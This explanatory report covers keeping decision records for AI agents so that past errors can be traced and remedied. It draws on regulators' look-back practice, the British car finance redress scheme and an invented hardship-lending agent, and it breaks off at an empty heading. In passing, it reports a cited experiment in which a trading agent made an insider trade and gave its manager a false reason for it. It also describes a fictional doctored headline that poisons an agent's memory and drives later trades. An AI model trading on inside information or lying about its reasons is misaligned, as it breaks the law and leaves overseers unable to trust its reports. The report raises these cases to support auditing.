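# Keeping records of AI agents' decisions so that past errors can be found and put right

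## What a look-back is and why an AI agent's decisions are hard to reopen

A look-back is a review of past decisions, often ordered by a regulator, to find errors and the people they harmed. Redress is the money or other correction that those people then receive. Banks, insurers and lenders have run look-backs for decades, and have often found them hard because they no longer had the records they needed. Firms now use AI agents to make the kinds of decisions that these reviews cover, and some of those decisions will need reopening too. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as changing an account or sending a payment.

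In an invented example, a consumer lender has an AI agent decide hardship requests, in which borrowers who have lost income ask to pay less for a while. The agent reads the request, looks up the account, consults the lender's policy documents, grants or refuses the request, and sends the letter. In two years it decides 60,000 requests and refuses 18,000. Then a complaints handler notices that one policy document leaves disability benefit out of a borrower's income, although the lender's own rules count it. The agent had refused borrowers who could have managed a reduced payment because they appeared unable to pay anything. Some then paid late fees, some have a default on their credit file, and a few lost a car.

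Correcting the document takes an afternoon, but correcting the 18,000 refusals is harder, because many of them were right for other reasons and nobody yet knows which ones depended on the mistake.

### Who orders a look-back and who checks it

Often nobody outside the firm orders a look-back. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms to start one themselves. Its *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes exercises in which a firm examines its past conduct, decides whether it owes customers anything, and provides the remedy without waiting for a complaint. *Consumer remediation* (2022), a guide for financial firms from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explains why firms shouldn't wait: customers very often have no way to know that they have lost anything. A borrower in the hardship case, for example, sees a refusal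 letter but never sees the policy document behind it.

Regulators can also compel a look-back. The FCA can make rules requiring firms to set up and run redress schemes (FCA, 2016), and it did so for car finance. Under a separate power, it can obtain an independent review from a "skilled person". The FCA sets the scope, the firm pays, and either may appoint the reviewer.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can order a bank to hire an independent consultant, as it did in the large foreclosure review of 2011. The OCC's *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013) allows the consultant either to do the whole look-back or to validate one done by the bank. The OCC vets the consultant and the contract, may inspect the working papers, and can demand more work after reading the final report. It disqualifies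 a consultant who has already assessed the policies at issue. By that standard, a consultancy that had approved the hardship policies before launch could not lead the review of the refusals.

Regulators do not always supervise look-backs closely. ASIC has told firms that it will generally not oversee their programmes, though it will consider action against those that fail to deliver fair and timely remediation. A firm may therefore investigate its own error, and whoever checks its work may be an outsider who arrives late. Both rely on what the firm recorded at the time, and the outsider has little else to go on.

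### Five questions

Whoever does the work, a look-back has to answer five questions about the hardship refusals.

1. Whom did the error affect? The lender needs every borrower whose refusal rested on the faulty document, including people who never complained and people who have since left. Firms get this wrong easily. The FCA describes an insurer that at first counted only customers from the day it noticed a software fault, and then had to work back to the day the fault began.
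2. What did the agent decide? This means the outcome as it reached the borrower: the date, the refusal, the wording of the letter, and what the lender then did to the account.
3. On what basis? The reviewer needs the facts that the agent had about the borrower and the policy text it used, in the version that stood on that day.
4. What should have happened? This is the counterfactual, the outcome had the error not been made. A borrower with no income of any kind might have met a refusal under the correct policy as well.
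5. What does the lender owe? ASIC sets the aim as returning people, as closely as possible, to the position they would otherwise have been in, with money or by other means. Refunding a late fee is simple and correcting a credit file is manageable. A repossessed car is harder.

Unlike the other four questions, the fourth can't be answered directly from a log, because it concerns a decision that nobody made. The reviewer has to work out that decision from the answer to the third question, so a gap in the basis of the original decision also affects the payment.

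### How an agent reaches a decision

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model has no information about a particular borrower until the surrounding software puts some into its input. The input includes standing instructions from the lender on the agent's task and limits. It also includes passages from the policy library that seem to match the request, which software finds and adds in a step called retrieval. The model can also call tools by writing a structured request, such as one for the last six months of payments on an account. The software carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The cycle repeats until the model calls the tool that records a refusal and sends the letter.

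Memory and handoffs between agents also matter for a look-back. Many agents have a memory, made up of notes saved in one case and read in later ones. An agent can also hand work to other agents. For example, the hardship agent might have a second agent read bank statements and report a monthly income.

The faulty document can affect a decision through each part in a different way. The search may return it for one request and not the next, depending on how the borrower worded the request. The agent may have saved a note that benefits do not count, and go on using it after the lender has corrected the document. Or the second agent may have read the document and reported an income with the benefit already taken out, so the agent that refused the request never had the document in its input. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, work through a fictional example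 of the memory problem. A trading agent receives a doctored headline on day 1 and stores a belief about a company based on it. The belief leads the agent to buy shares on days 3 and 5, and a review begins only after a loss on day 9. They found no agent design that recorded which later decisions had relied on which belief.

A trace is the time-ordered log of an agent's model calls, tool calls and messages during one task. Provenance is the set of recorded links from a result back to the data, instructions and steps that produced it. A trace can show that the faulty document was in the model's input before the refusal without showing whether the refusal was based on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false note in memory can cause an action without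 supporting it. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reviewer has to infer the connections.

### Replay and re-run

An investigator can either replay an old run or re-run it. A replay steps through the run using the stored model outputs and tool responses, without calling the model again. A re-run calls the model again on the stored inputs, and the output may differ from the original.

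Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, present software that records an agent at every point where something unpredictable enters the run, such as a model's answer or a tool's response, and later replays the run by serving those recorded answers back to the program. On six recorded failures, with simulated models, a full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. For the hardship lender, a replay would help to show what the agent decided and what information it had. It could not show what should have happened, because every stored answer comes from a run that used the faulty policy. To find that out, the lender must either re-run the case with the corrected document or have a person decide it.

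Re-running also has a problem, which *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, describes this way: "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment."

### Clerks, formulas and agents

Conventional software can also be wrong for years. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), which settled a case against Wells Fargo, describes an error similar to the invented one. From at least 2011 to April 2018, the bank assessed requests for mortgage modifications using faulty formulas that overstated attorneys' fees, and it failed to offer modifications to some borrowers who qualified. The bank noticed the problem in late 2013, concluded that it had not hurt borrowers' chances, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked.

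The reported number of victims kept rising. In August 2018, Fortune (2018) reported about 625 wrongly refused customers and 400 foreclosures, with $8 million set aside. By November, according to Fortune (2018), the bank's figures were 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. The consent order gave a total of roughly 3,200 accounts and $77.2 million, though that may include other wrong outcomes that the earlier counts left out.

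If a reviewer puts the right fee and the borrower's stored figures into a formula, it gives the decision the borrower should have had, and gives the same one every time. A clerk's decision can't be rerun this way, but the reviewer can interview the clerk or the supervisor who signed off the file. After two years, they will remember little about one refusal among thousands. Clerks would also have followed the faulty document, but some might have queried it or quietly ignored it. An agent's decisions can vary much as a clerk's do, and it can make as many of them as a formula can.

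Part of this variation comes from how computers do arithmetic. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model always take the most likely next piece of text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of requests a server is processing together. One changed digit can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed (the number that starts its random choices) avoids this problem and repeats its answers exactly.

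*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how much repeated runs differ. The paper uses the word "replay", but these were re-runs in the sense used above. On 50 synthetic data-repair cases, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, recorded the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. Newer models may do better or worse, but any such variation complicates the fourth question. Suppose the lender re-runs one refusal with the corrected policy and the agent grants the request. The correction may have changed the outcome, or the borrower may have been a borderline case whom the agent would have approved on a second try even with the faulty document.

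The agent that made a decision may no longer exist when the decision is reviewed. Ren and colleagues note that suppliers update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the version that is running. The lender also changes the agent when it edits the instructions or replaces the search software. If the lender rents the model, some of the evidence is on the supplier's servers. The lender can keep every word it sent and received, but the supplier controls the model itself and the exact conditions under which it ran on the day of the decision.

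A reviewer also can't recover the agent's original reasons by asking for them. If asked today why it refused a borrower two years ago, the model will write a new, fluent answer from whatever file the reviewer supplies. An explanation saved at the time is better, but Ren and colleagues still treat it as a claim to test. They cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason for it.

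### How much an agent can leave behind

An agent can still leave a far fuller record than any clerk, because everything that enters or leaves a model passes through software that can store it. A clerk leaves no record of what they glanced at, half remembered or decided not to bother with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and even the plans an agent considered and rejected.

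Recording also takes little computing time. In the tests by Chawla and Koul, it added 23 millionths of a second at each point, or 0.008% of the 0.3 seconds they assumed a model call takes. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 thousandths of a second for a system that also checks each action before it runs and makes its records tamper-evident, so that later changes or deletions can be detected.

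Such a record can be kept, but in practice it may be incomplete. Ren and colleagues looked for five things in the research on trading agents: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. Even software built for comparing runs can lose important information. In the experiments that Khatchadourian analysed, the program rewrote its logs and left the tool outputs blank for cases in which the decision had changed between attempts, which are the cases a reviewer would most want to read.

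Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and none of the relevant records contains that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. The hardship lender could have two years of traces, including every account lookup and every letter, and still be unable to answer the first question if its software recorded that the agent had searched the policy library but not which passages the search returned.

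## What missing records cost: the British car finance scheme

British car lenders face much the same problem as the hardship lender, with older records and far more customers. In March 2026 the FCA made rules requiring them to reopen loans going back to 2007 and compensate borrowers who never learned how the dealer earned its commission. Many of these loans ended long ago, and dealers hold some of the evidence. The FCA therefore had to decide what a lender should do about each type of missing fact, and whether the lender or the borrower should lose out.

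### The commission and the scheme

Car buyers who borrow usually do so through the dealer, who acts as a broker and earns a commission from the lender. The FCA (2026) lists three arrangements that borrowers should have known about. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, which the FCA banned in January 2021, the dealer could adjust the borrower's interest rate to earn more commission. Under a high commission arrangement, the commission was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan. Under a tie, the dealer had to send borrowers to one lender only, or give that lender first refusal. A borrower may qualify for redress if the loan involved any of these arrangements and nobody properly disclosed it. Exceptions include interest-free loans and very small commissions.

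The scheme covers loans signed between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024, and the FCA estimates that 12.1 million agreements are eligible. The FCA assumes that 75% of people entitled to redress will receive it. On that basis, it expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion in redress, an average of £829 per agreement, and to spend another £1.6 billion running the scheme.

The running costs work out at about £132 for every eligible agreement, or £176 for every one that ends in a payment. Missing records explain only part of this, and correspondence also adds to it. The FCA says lenders' delivery costs fell by over 40% from its original proposals, partly because it dropped recorded delivery and letters to customers who are owed nothing. It also estimates that dealing with the complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more. As a rough guide, reviewing the hardship lender's 18,000 refusals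 at £132 each would cost about £2.4 million before any compensation, and that lender would have to design its own method.

The FCA wrote two sets of rules, dividing the loans at 1 April 2014. Some respondents had questioned its power to include the older loans, and it did not want a dispute about those to hold up payment on the newer ones. The FCA's *Motor Finance Commission Consumer Redress Scheme (2007-2014) Instrument 2026* (2026) governs the older loans, for which data is scarcest. It takes a lender through five steps:

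1. Identify the complaints already received, and check whether each loan falls within the scheme and involved one of the three arrangements.
2. Do the same for loans that nobody has complained about, and invite the borrowers whose loans qualify to opt in.
3. Decide whether poor disclosure made the relationship unfair, and whether the unfairness caused a loss.
4. Calculate the redress.
5. Send a provisional decision, which the borrower has a month to accept or dispute, and then a final one if necessary.

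### Where a lender looks for a missing fact

Suppose a lender needs to know how much commission it paid on a loan from 2010. The FCA tells it to start with primary records. These include its terms with the dealer, financial records of the commission, and the borrower's file, with the loan agreement and any documents the borrower received before signing. If those don't show the amount, the lender considers whether wider evidence from the same period, such as transaction data, spreadsheets, board papers and template letters, supports a reasonable assumption about it.

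If the lender still lacks what it needs, it must ask the dealer. The dealer has a month to search thoroughly and either hand over the information or confirm that it holds none. A dealer that doesn't answer, or answers only in part, gets a reminder and another 14 days.

The lender may then ask the borrower or a credit reference agency, but it doesn't have to. Next it tries to reconstruct the figure from the files of borrowers in a similar position. It must take account of the year, the type and value of the vehicle, the amount borrowed, and the cost of the credit relative to the vehicle's value. If that fails too, it uses a default. Reconstructed figures and defaults are both proxy values, which are estimates used in place of facts that were never recorded or have been lost.

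If a lender has no record of the commission, it uses the median across all the loans that the same dealer introduced to it in the same financial year. If it can't calculate that, it uses the median for a dealer that worked with it on similar terms. It fills in a missing interest rate the same way. Other defaults are cruder. A lender that has lost the loan amount looks the car up in a valuation guide and takes off 10% for a typical deposit. If it can't work out when a new car's loan began, even from the payments, it uses 1 March or 1 September, depending on when the car was registered. If it lacks the information to calculate an early repayment, it assumes that the loan ran its full term.

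The lender must give the borrower a provisional decision that includes the assumptions and reconstructions behind the payment, and enough about the evidence for the borrower to challenge it. The lender must then keep the completed assessment for at least five years.

A lender may also have a figure on record without knowing how it was calculated. *Motor finance commissions*, a guide from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, gives the example of rebates for borrowers who repaid early. Many lenders will have changed how they calculated these rebates over the 17 years, and some may have to rebuild old systems to understand the original logic. If an AI agent relies on a calculator or an affordability tool, a reviewer could likewise have the stored answer but no copy of the software that produced it.

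### Who bears the burden

Who loses out from a missing record depends on which fact is missing.

Once a lender has found one of the three arrangements, the FCA rules put the burden of proof on the lender. It must presume that the borrower was not adequately told about the arrangement, unless it has evidence to the contrary. It must then presume that the relationship was unfair and that the unfairness caused a loss. A copy of a disclosure document isn't enough. The lender also needs evidence, or reasonable grounds to believe, that the borrower learned of its contents before signing. In place of a copy, the lender can rely on a template or on what similar customers received, but only after taking reasonable steps to check that the material dates from the right period.

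To rebut the presumption of loss, a lender has to show that the borrower probably couldn't have got a lower rate from any other lender the dealer worked with. It can't use this defence where the unfairness came from discretionary commission. The FCA's examples of suitable evidence include a screenshot of the dealer's system from the time, showing the rates available to that borrower. A dealer could have saved one in seconds in 2010, but would probably have seen no reason to.

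The burden shifts to the borrower when the lender can't tell whether any of the three arrangements existed. Once the lender has searched its records and asked the dealer, it may conclude that the evidence is insufficient and pay nothing. A borrower who complained gets a letter explaining this and at least a month to send in documents. If those documents conflict with equally relevant evidence from the lender, the lender must accept the borrower's version unless it can show a clear basis for rejecting it. The FCA doesn't require the letter for borrowers who never complained, so they may not find out that the lender looked at their loan and couldn't reach an answer.

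So a lender that kept its commission terms but lost its proof of disclosure will probably have to pay, while a lender that lost both may not. The FCA limits this awkward incentive by expecting lenders and dealers to have kept the relevant records for loans with discretionary commission that ended on or after 11 January 2018, and for loans with the other arrangements that ended on or after 20 December 2018. A four-year loan from 2010 ended too early for either date to apply. The rules also make lenders report each month how many borrowers they turned away for lack of evidence, but the FCA says this reporting has stopped during the litigation described below.

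A missing commission figure can help both the borrower and the lender. It helps the borrower on an older loan, because a lender that can't show the commission was £120 or less can't use the exception for small commissions. But it helps the lender if nothing shows that the commission was high, because the lender may then treat the high commission arrangement as absent.

### How scarce data shaped the rate adjustment

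To estimate a borrower's loss, a lender needs to know what interest rate the borrower would have paid if treated fairly. Nobody recorded that rate because nobody offered it, so the FCA estimated an adjustment to the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan including charges. For loans from April 2014 onwards, lenders calculate the loss as if the APR had been 17% lower, so an APR of 10% becomes 8.3%. For earlier loans, they reduce the APR by 21%, so 10% becomes 7.9%.

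The FCA calculated the 17% by comparing loans with discretionary commission against loans on which the dealer earned a flat fee, using agreements from 2017 to 2021 (*Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1*, 2026). Of the 16 lenders that supplied data for both 2017 and the later years, two did not submit credit scores, so the FCA had to leave them out of this comparison.

For loans before 2014, the FCA had no comparable dataset. Lenders told it that little data was available, and it decided that collecting what there was would risk delay with no guarantee of a better estimate. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme analyst briefing* (2026) does give some averages. Before April 2014, the average APR was 13.6% with discretionary commission and 8.3% without it, compared with 10.5% and 9.1% after that date. The much wider gap in the earlier years suggested that borrowers had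 lost more then, but simple averages couldn't show how much more because they can't separate the effect of commission from other differences between the borrowers.

The FCA settled on 21%, roughly halfway between 17% and 26%. It chose 26% as the upper end because a 26% adjustment makes the estimated loss equal, on average, to the commission, and it reserves repayment of the commission for the worst cases. Using 21% instead of 17% adds £31 to the average payment on an older loan. That may well be a fair compromise, but better records could have led to a higher or lower figure.

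### One loan, with and without its commission record

About 90,000 borrowers with the most extreme commissions will receive the whole commission plus interest. Everyone else will receive the average of the estimated loss and the commission, plus interest, up to a cap. The cap is the lowest of three limits, one of which is 90% of the commission plus interest. The other two depend on the cost of the credit and don't affect the example below. The FCA expects caps to reduce about one payment in three.

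Take an invented borrower who borrowed £10,250 in 2010, over four years at an APR of 12%, from a lender with a discretionary commission arrangement. If the payment schedule is missing, the FCA has the lender rebuild it with a standard formula:

M = (P × r) / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here M is the monthly payment, P is the amount borrowed, r is the APR divided by 12, and n is the number of months. At an APR of 12%, the payment is £269.92. Reducing the APR by 21%, to 9.48%, lowers the payment to £257.41. The difference of £12.51 a month adds up to an estimated loss of £600 over 48 months.

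Suppose the lender's records show a commission of £900, which is close to the average of £876 for discretionary loans in the FCA sample before the ban. The average of £600 and £900 is £750. This is below the cap of £810 (90% of £900), so the borrower gets the full £750, before interest.

If the lender has lost the commission record, it has to use the dealer's median for that year. This varies, but across the FCA's sample of loans from 2017 to 2022 the median commission was £526. With that figure, the average falls to £563 and the cap falls to £473, so the borrower gets £473. That is £277 less than the borrower would have received with the record, a loss of more than a third.

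Other borrowers gain. If the dealer earned £300, the borrower would receive £270 with an intact record but receives £473 under the default. Overall, though, the losses probably exceed the gains. Some commissions in the sample were very large, which raised the mean to £737, well above the median. If individual dealers' loans follow the same pattern, and lenders lost records at random, filling the gaps with medians would understate total commission by more than a quarter. The median also covers all of a dealer's loans, including those without discretionary commission, which tended to earn the dealer less. Matching similar borrowers first should reduce both problems, but only where enough of their records survive.

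### The legal challenge

For now, lenders don't have to pay anything under the scheme. Four organisations have challenged it in the Upper Tribunal: the consumer group Consumer Voice, the British car finance arms of Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, and CA Auto Finance, owned by the French bank Crédit Agricole. According to the FCA's *Legal challenges to motor finance compensation scheme*, they argue that the rules are unlawful, in whole or in part, and want the tribunal to quash them.

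Norman (2026) reports in *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders* that the lenders accuse the FCA of working backwards to justify the redress. Whether or not they are right, the 21% figure is open to that charge because the FCA chose it partly by looking at what borrowers would receive. The dispute also covers how lenders decide that a complaint came too late, and an exception for ties where the lender, the manufacturer and the dealer visibly shared a brand. Consumer Voice is challenging the scheme from the consumer side, and tells the tribunal in its statement of grounds that it is acting in the public interest (Consumer Voice, 2026).

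The FCA defends the scheme as lawful and as the quickest, fairest and most efficient way to compensate people. According to Holloway (2026), in *FCA Motor Finance Challenge*, the FCA asked the tribunal in July 2026 to strike out Consumer Voice's challenge, alleging that Consumer Voice and its law firm, Courmacs Legal, had shown a "want of candour" about their commercial motives.

Also in July, the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme on terms the FCA had agreed with the challengers. According to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026), lenders need not calculate or pay redress, or write to borrowers about money owed under the scheme. They must still identify the loans, gather data on commission and disclosure, and notify most complainants who are owed nothing. Dealers must still answer requests for records within a month. This division is sensible because the evidence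 will only get harder to find. Lenders would need much of it even if the scheme failed, because the FCA has told them to be ready to resolve complaints individually.

The tribunal had considered a hearing in December 2026. In October it chose February 2027 instead, to allow for expert evidence and to make the FCA disclose more about its redress calculations, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*. Later that month it lengthened the hearing, which is now due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). The FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals. Borrowers could wait until 2028 or later if it loses and tries to design a revised scheme.

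### The regulator's own error

On 26 November 2026 the FCA announced that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% adjustment. *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that it discovered this while preparing its response to the legal challenges. Early work suggested that the correct figure was within one percentage point of 17% and that average compensation would change by less than £10 per agreement. According to Wraight's *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (2026), the FCA apologised for the uncertainty and asked Barclays to pause the settlement offers it had been making to its customers. Two of the challengers were due to serve expert evidence the next day, and the FCA said it would discuss that deadline with them and the court.

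The error is small for any one borrower, but it could total as much as £90 million across the roughly nine million payments the FCA expects. It may also affect the older loans, because the FCA's figure of 21% is the midpoint of a range with 17% at one end. Any change to the 17% would move that midpoint by half as much.

The whole estimate depends on comparing one category of loan with another, and the FCA had trouble categorising loans from the start. It went back to several lenders for more information about loans they had labelled "other", and even in the updated sample it didn't know the commission model for 11% of loans. Before the 2021 ban, these unknown loans had the highest average commission and the highest average APR of any category. Putting a batch of them in the wrong group could noticeably shift the comparison, and the same risk applies if the November error involved different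 loans.

During the consultation in late 2025, the FCA let outsiders check its work in a data room at its London office. Laptops there held the loan data, with borrowers' identities disguised, and the code needed to repeat the FCA's main analyses. Twenty-nine people from 11 firms used the room, but they checked the consultation version of the work. The FCA later enlarged the sample by more than half, adding another lender and earlier years, and the 17% comes from that larger sample.

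Even repeating the analysis might not have exposed the mistake, because code that reads a wrong label gives the same wrong answer every time. A checker would also need to know what the lender first submitted, which rule or person assigned each label, and what changed when more information arrived.

The hardship lender will face this problem as soon as it starts its own review. It will have to label each of its 18,000 refusals as affected or not, perhaps using another AI model for much of the work, and some of the labels will be wrong. If the lender keeps the reason for each label, along with dated versions of the list and the payment formula, it can later find the borrowers it paid too little without having to review the refusals again.

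### From gaps to fields

The table pairs each of the main gaps in the car finance records with something that the hardship lender's agent, or the lender itself, could store at the time. A full agent record needs more than these fields, but their absence has already proved expensive.

| Missing in car finance | What the lender does without it | Field to store for the hardship agent |
|---|---|---|
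| Which commission arrangement applied to the loan | May treat the arrangement as absent and pay nothing | The instructions and policy passages in the agent's input, with their versions |
| Proof that the borrower received the disclosure | Presumes that nobody disclosed the arrangement | The letter as sent, with the date and proof of delivery |
| The amount of commission | Looks for similar borrowers, then uses a median | Each figure behind the decision, such as income and benefits, as a number with its source |
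| The rates open to the borrower on the day | Cannot rebut the presumption of loss | The payment plans available that day, and the conditions for each |
| Actual payments and early repayment | Assumes that the loan ran to its full term | A decision number that links the refusal to later fees, credit file entries and repossession |
| Documents that only the dealer held | Asks the dealer, waits a month, and sends a reminder | The lender's own copy of everything that outside tools, suppliers and other agents returned |
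| The logic of old rebate software | May have to rebuild the system | The version of each tool the agent called, with a working copy of its code or rules |
| The source of each loan's category | Relies on a rate adjustment that may need correcting | For each label added in a review: the original data, the rule or person that assigned it, the date, and any later change |

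## Recording what an agent did and on what basis

The car finance lenders now have to reconstruct facts that somebody could once have saved in seconds. A firm running an AI agent can save such facts while the agent works, if it decides in advance what to save. The aim is auditability, which means that an authorised person can reconstruct and check what the agent decided and did. To achieve this, the hardship lender needs a decision record, meaning everything stored about one decision: its inputs, versions, steps, actions and result, and the person affected.

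The lender shouldn't leave the recording to whoever programs each tool. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes agent software that logs inconsistently. It proposes one shared piece of code that writes an entry before and after every action, and whenever one fails.

### What to store, and why

The record begins with the request as it arrived, including attachments. If the lender keeps only a summary and it omits a benefit, a reviewer can't tell whether the borrower never mentioned the benefit or the software dropped it. The record then gives the rule that gave the agent authority to decide this kind of case. An agent that may decide requests only on loans under £10,000 has made a mistake if it refuses a request on a larger loan, even if it applied the hardship policy correctly.

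The lender needs to record both the version number and the full text of the agent's instructions and of each policy. Version numbers let a reviewer sort thousands of refusals quickly, and the full text shows what the agent was given even if somebody edited a document without changing its number. The lender should also record word for word the passages that the agent's search returned, because a link to the policy library will open the current version, which may differ from the one the agent read.

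The record should show which model produced the answer, as well as the model named in the lender's settings. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, has separate fields for the two in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. In its examples, the software requests "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". The supplier's name can also be wrong, because several hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the logging software may record OpenAI when another company's model produced the answer. The record should also include the temperature, any seed, and any limit on the length of the answer.

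The lender should keep the full text given to the model, in order, for every call. The surrounding software may trim some parts to fit, so a reviewer who has only the separate parts can't be sure what the model received.

Memory needs more than a copy of each note. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, propose storing seven other facts with its content:

- what permits the note to influence an action
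- which users and tasks it covers
- whether the agent may revise it
- where it came from
- which decisions it influenced
- what kind of note it is, such as evidence or a standing policy
- when the agent wrote it

Most memory systems reportedly store only the content explicitly. Ren and colleagues found no design for a trading agent that links this content to later decisions. When an agent revises a note, the system should keep the old version because earlier decisions relied on it.

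For each tool call, the lender should keep the agent's request and the response. The response is often the only evidence of the borrower's circumstances that day, because the live account will have changed since. The lender also needs the state of the account before and after the decision, because a tool can report success even though the account did not change as intended, and any loss starts with the difference between the two states.

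If a person approved the decision, the record should include their name, the time, and what they had on screen, because a supervisor who approved a one-line summary hasn't checked the income figure. If no approval was required, the record should include that too, because a reviewer can't tell whether a blank means approval was unnecessary or skipped. The last item in the record is the message to the borrower, as delivered.

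Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft standard for agent logs, requires high-risk systems to write one record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another afterwards. If the hardship agent crashed between refusing a request and sending the letter, the first record would have no matching second one, and the lender would know to check whether the borrower was told of the refusal.

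### One refusal in full

The table shows an invented record for one of the 18,000 refusals. As in the earlier example, a second agent, here called the statement agent, works out the borrower's monthly income. The stored record would hold the full text wherever the table gives a short description.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision H-31882; borrower 20417; loan 7750; hardship agent run R-901; statement agent run S-412 |
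| Request as received | Web form, 9 October 2025, 10:02: "My hours were cut in August. Can I pay less until spring?" Three months of bank statements attached |
| Authority | Rule 6: the agent may grant or refuse requests on loans under £10,000 |
| Instructions and policies | Hardship agent instructions v23; statement agent instructions v9; Hardship Policy v12; Income Guide v7 |
| Model and settings | Both agents requested "model-m"; "model-m-2025-08-14" answered; temperature 0; no seed |
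| Text given to the model | Every input to both agents, in full and in order |
| Retrieved passages, run R-901 | Hardship Policy v12, section 4: refuse if the borrower has nothing left after essential costs |
| Retrieved passages, run S-412 | Income Guide v7, section 2: "Income means wages, self-employed earnings and pensions." |
| Memory | Read: nothing. Written: note N-88, "Borrower 20417 has no spare income", from run R-901 |
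| Tool calls, run S-412 | Statement reader: £620 a month in wages, £480 a month in disability benefit, £940 a month in essential costs |
| Tool calls, run R-901 | Account lookup: state before, as below. Plan lookup: lowest reduced payment £90 a month. Statement agent: income £620, costs £940. Affordability calculator v3.1: –£320. Refusal and letter tools: both succeeded |
| Human approval | None required under rule 6 |
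| Account before | Balance £4,860; payment £210 a month; one payment missed; collections on hold |
| Account after | Same balance and payment; request closed; hold on collections removed |
| Message sent | Letter L-5530, emailed at 10:06, with the text and proof of delivery |
| Model's stated reason | "Essential costs exceed income, so no reduced payment is affordable." |

A reviewer who starts with the letter can follow the links back to the faulty policy document:

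1. Letter L-5530 carries decision number H-31882, which leads to the refusal in run R-901.
2. Before refusing, the hardship agent received a result of –£320 from the affordability calculator.
3. The calculator had subtracted costs of £940 from an income of £620. Both figures came from the statement agent, in run S-412.
4. In that run, the statement reader returned £620 in wages and £480 in disability benefit. The statement agent reported an income of £620, so it had left out the benefit.
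5. The statement agent's search had returned section 2 of the Income Guide, version 7. That section lists the kinds of income and doesn't include disability benefit, though the lender's own rules count it.

With the benefit, the borrower had an income of £1,100 and £160 left after essential costs, enough for the £90 plan.

The hardship agent never had the Income Guide in its input, so a search of run R-901 alone would have found no error. Searching the policy text for "disability" wouldn't have helped either, because the fault is a missing word. The reviewer needs the guide's version number and the link between the two runs.

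The record also shows that the agent saved a note saying this borrower has no spare income, and correcting the guide will not change that note. If the borrower applies again, the agent may read it and refuse again. Ding and colleagues warn that when somebody corrects a fact, memory systems rarely re-examine what an agent has derived from it.

### The record as a graph

The five steps follow a provenance graph, in which points stand for things and events, and labelled lines show how they connect. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for such graphs called PROV. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a policy passage, an income figure or a letter. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a search or a calculation. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the lender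 and its supervisors are agents as well as the AI systems.

Activities use entities and generate new ones. Part of the hardship refusal looks like this:

Income Guide v7, section 2 → *used by* → income assessment → *generated* → £620 → *used by* → affordability calculation → *generated* → –£320 → *used by* → refusal → *generated* → letter L-5530

An ordinary log can list the same items in time order, but without the arrows. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave time order out of their graph's links because one step may follow another without relying on it. They also record each tool call as an activity and its output as a separate entity, so the reviewer can follow one output into several later steps. The £620, for example, went into both the calculation and the saved note.

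Wang and colleagues sort the links in such a graph by origin, and a reviewer can trust some kinds more than others. The software running the agent can directly log that an activity used or generated something. Whether a result depended on a particular input is an inference that somebody has to test by changing the input or tracking how information flowed. Links that rest only on the agent's own account are the least trustworthy.

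In the example, the graph shows that the income assessment used the guide, but not that the guide caused the omission. The statement agent might have failed to recognise the benefit payment for some other reason. The stored amounts prove that the income was £480 too low, which is enough to reopen this case. But the lender still has to find the cause, because a fault in recognising payments would have affected different borrowers than a fault in the guide would.

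Wang and colleagues argue against recording every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Step-level logs already capture what each activity used and generated, and more detailed logs still can't show whether the output depended on what was used. They would rather spend the money on being able to rerun steps with changed inputs, and on having people judge, by a fixed standard, whether the evidence supported the result. That seems right for the hardship lender, whose reviewers would gain little from a token-by-token log but would need the record of the £480.

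### Carrying identifiers between agents and companies

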